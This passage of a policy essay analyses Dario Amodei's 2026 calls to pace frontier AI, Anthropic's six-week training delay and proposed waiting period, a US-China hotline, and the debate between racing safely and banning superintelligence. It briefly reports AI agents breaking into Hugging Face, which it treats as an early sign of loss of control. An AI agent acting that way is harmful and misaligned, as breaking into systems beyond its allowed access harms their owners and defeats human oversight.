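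This is the best evidence that hostile language does not have to prevent talks, but it isn't evidence that Amodei's essay produced them. According to Chen, the two governments were already planning to discuss the risks of frontier AI in mid-September, and sources had said the subject could come up at the summit. The essay was two days old at that point.

The dialogue isn't much of a restraint either. A hotline can stop a misunderstanding from becoming a war, and MIRI's sequence of steps toward a treaty also includes secure channels near the beginning. But a hotline doesn't limit what either country may build, and Trump made his remark about brakes within days of the announcement. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, applauded the hotline in a footnote and then turned to domestic law.

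### What Anthropic did by itself

That second essay appeared on 30 November. Amodei asked for a law with five elements: risk assessments before a company trains or internally uses a new frontier model, compulsory testing, embedded evaluators, a waiting period, and a power to block models too capable for their safeguards. Under the waiting period, the newest idea, a much more capable model could do safety work but could not help build its successors for the first 60 to 90 days, to give people time to study it. A qualified agency could extend the period. Amodei did not want caps on computing power, and he proposed no figures for the thresholds at which a regulator could step in, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

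Anthropic had meanwhile delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It was also testing a 14-day version of the waiting period. It had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and planned to move more than a hundred others. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes Amodei's written statement that no security incident had caused the delay.

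Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of a six-to-twelve-month lead. America lost less than that, because Anthropic's rivals did not stop. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" for a company whose American competitors are rarely more than a few months away.

He had a point. Under Anthropic's February policy, as Semafor described it, the company did not have to pause when it had no significant lead. It had no such lead in November but delayed anyway, so it seems to have done more than it had promised. But it called these measures experiments rather than permanent commitments, and it could end them more easily than it dropped an earlier pledge.

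### Arguments or accidents

In 2025 Amodei told people who wanted a pause to find evidence that would convince two superpowers. AI agents later provided some by breaking into Hugging Face. Amodei gives that incident and the acceleration of AI research as his two reasons for changing his position. Neither was a new argument to him. Aschenbrenner, Bensinger and Tegmark had all described AI that builds better AI, but Amodei says he changed his position when he saw this begin.

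The timing partly supports him. The companies endorsed the employees' letter in July, which required little of them, and Anthropic made its first firm commitment in September. Since the letter and the break-in both date from July, their effects are hard to separate. Coxon's resignation is a third cause, and Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, credits it with taking safety worries into the mainstream just before Amodei published.

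Years of warnings probably affected how people understood the Hugging Face attack. Without them, engineers might have treated it as bad computer security, as some people still did. Amodei saw it as a small version of loss of control because he already believed that loss of control was possible. Employees who believed the same thing had a letter ready to sign. This is the most believable way in which insider urgency helped, but the urgency that helped was about the danger, and people who rejected the race had been warning about that all along.

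Alberto also offers a less flattering explanation, that American companies could slow down because China was too far behind to take advantage. If so, Aschenbrenner's case for a lead deserves some credit. Amodei now argued much the same. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes his answer on China, which is that America has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain Beijing. To that end, Amodei backed the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills. Mowshowitz agreed with all of this.

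But the lead can't be the whole explanation. By most estimates, China was closer in 2026 than Aschenbrenner thought safe, and the American companies had been ahead in 2024 and 2025 without slowing down. A lead may have made caution feasible, but it took an accident to make anybody want to slow down.

Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and some readers took the September essay for marketing. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Sam Altman agreed about pacing and promised to accept embedded evaluators, while Elon Musk wrote only "Dario is right". It adds that the industry kept raising enormous sums for larger systems. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, suspected that rules written for companies with large legal teams would let those companies shut out new competitors.

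Delaying its next product would probably cost a company more than the publicity is worth. But Amodei admits that responsible behaviour attracts recruits and sometimes customers, so a commercial motive and a sincere one could lead to the same decision. Le Pogam's complaint is also weaker than it sounds, because the proposed law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and a start-up would not face the legal costs until it had caught up.

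### Racing safely and not racing

Tegmark described two camps among safety advocates, and Amodei seems to belong to the one that wants to race to superintelligence safely, though he would object to the description. In his account of the "Race to the Top", Anthropic sets an example, job candidates and customers reward it, and competitors copy it. He insists that the term does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

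He also concedes that this works better for a company in the lead and that being in the lead speeds up everyone else. Mowshowitz took the concession further, writing that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to win the argument about safety, and so it draws others into both races. That might be a reasonable trade if Anthropic's standards were high enough to make superintelligence safe, but Mowshowitz considers them woefully inadequate. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can set an example from second place.

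The slowdown has made the division easier to see, because both groups now want AI development to slow down and they still disagree. In his November essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Nobody is in a position to enforce that promise, and Anthropic had withdrawn a smaller one nine months earlier.

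Safety experts replied that pacing would not prevent the most dangerous advances, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). "Blog posts are nice," Representative Greg Casar wrote on the night Amodei's essay came out. "Laws are better." He and Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI.

Amodei wants laws too, so the disagreement is over what they should forbid. His would let a company build superintelligence once a regulator is satisfied with its safeguards, but the regulator would have to decide how strict to be while China is perhaps eight months behind. Casar and Sanders' ban would prohibit building superintelligence at all, though it would bind only Americans. Neither approach works for very long unless Beijing agrees to something similar. Bensinger had asked for such an agreement in June 2024, but more than two years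 later the two governments had only a hotline.
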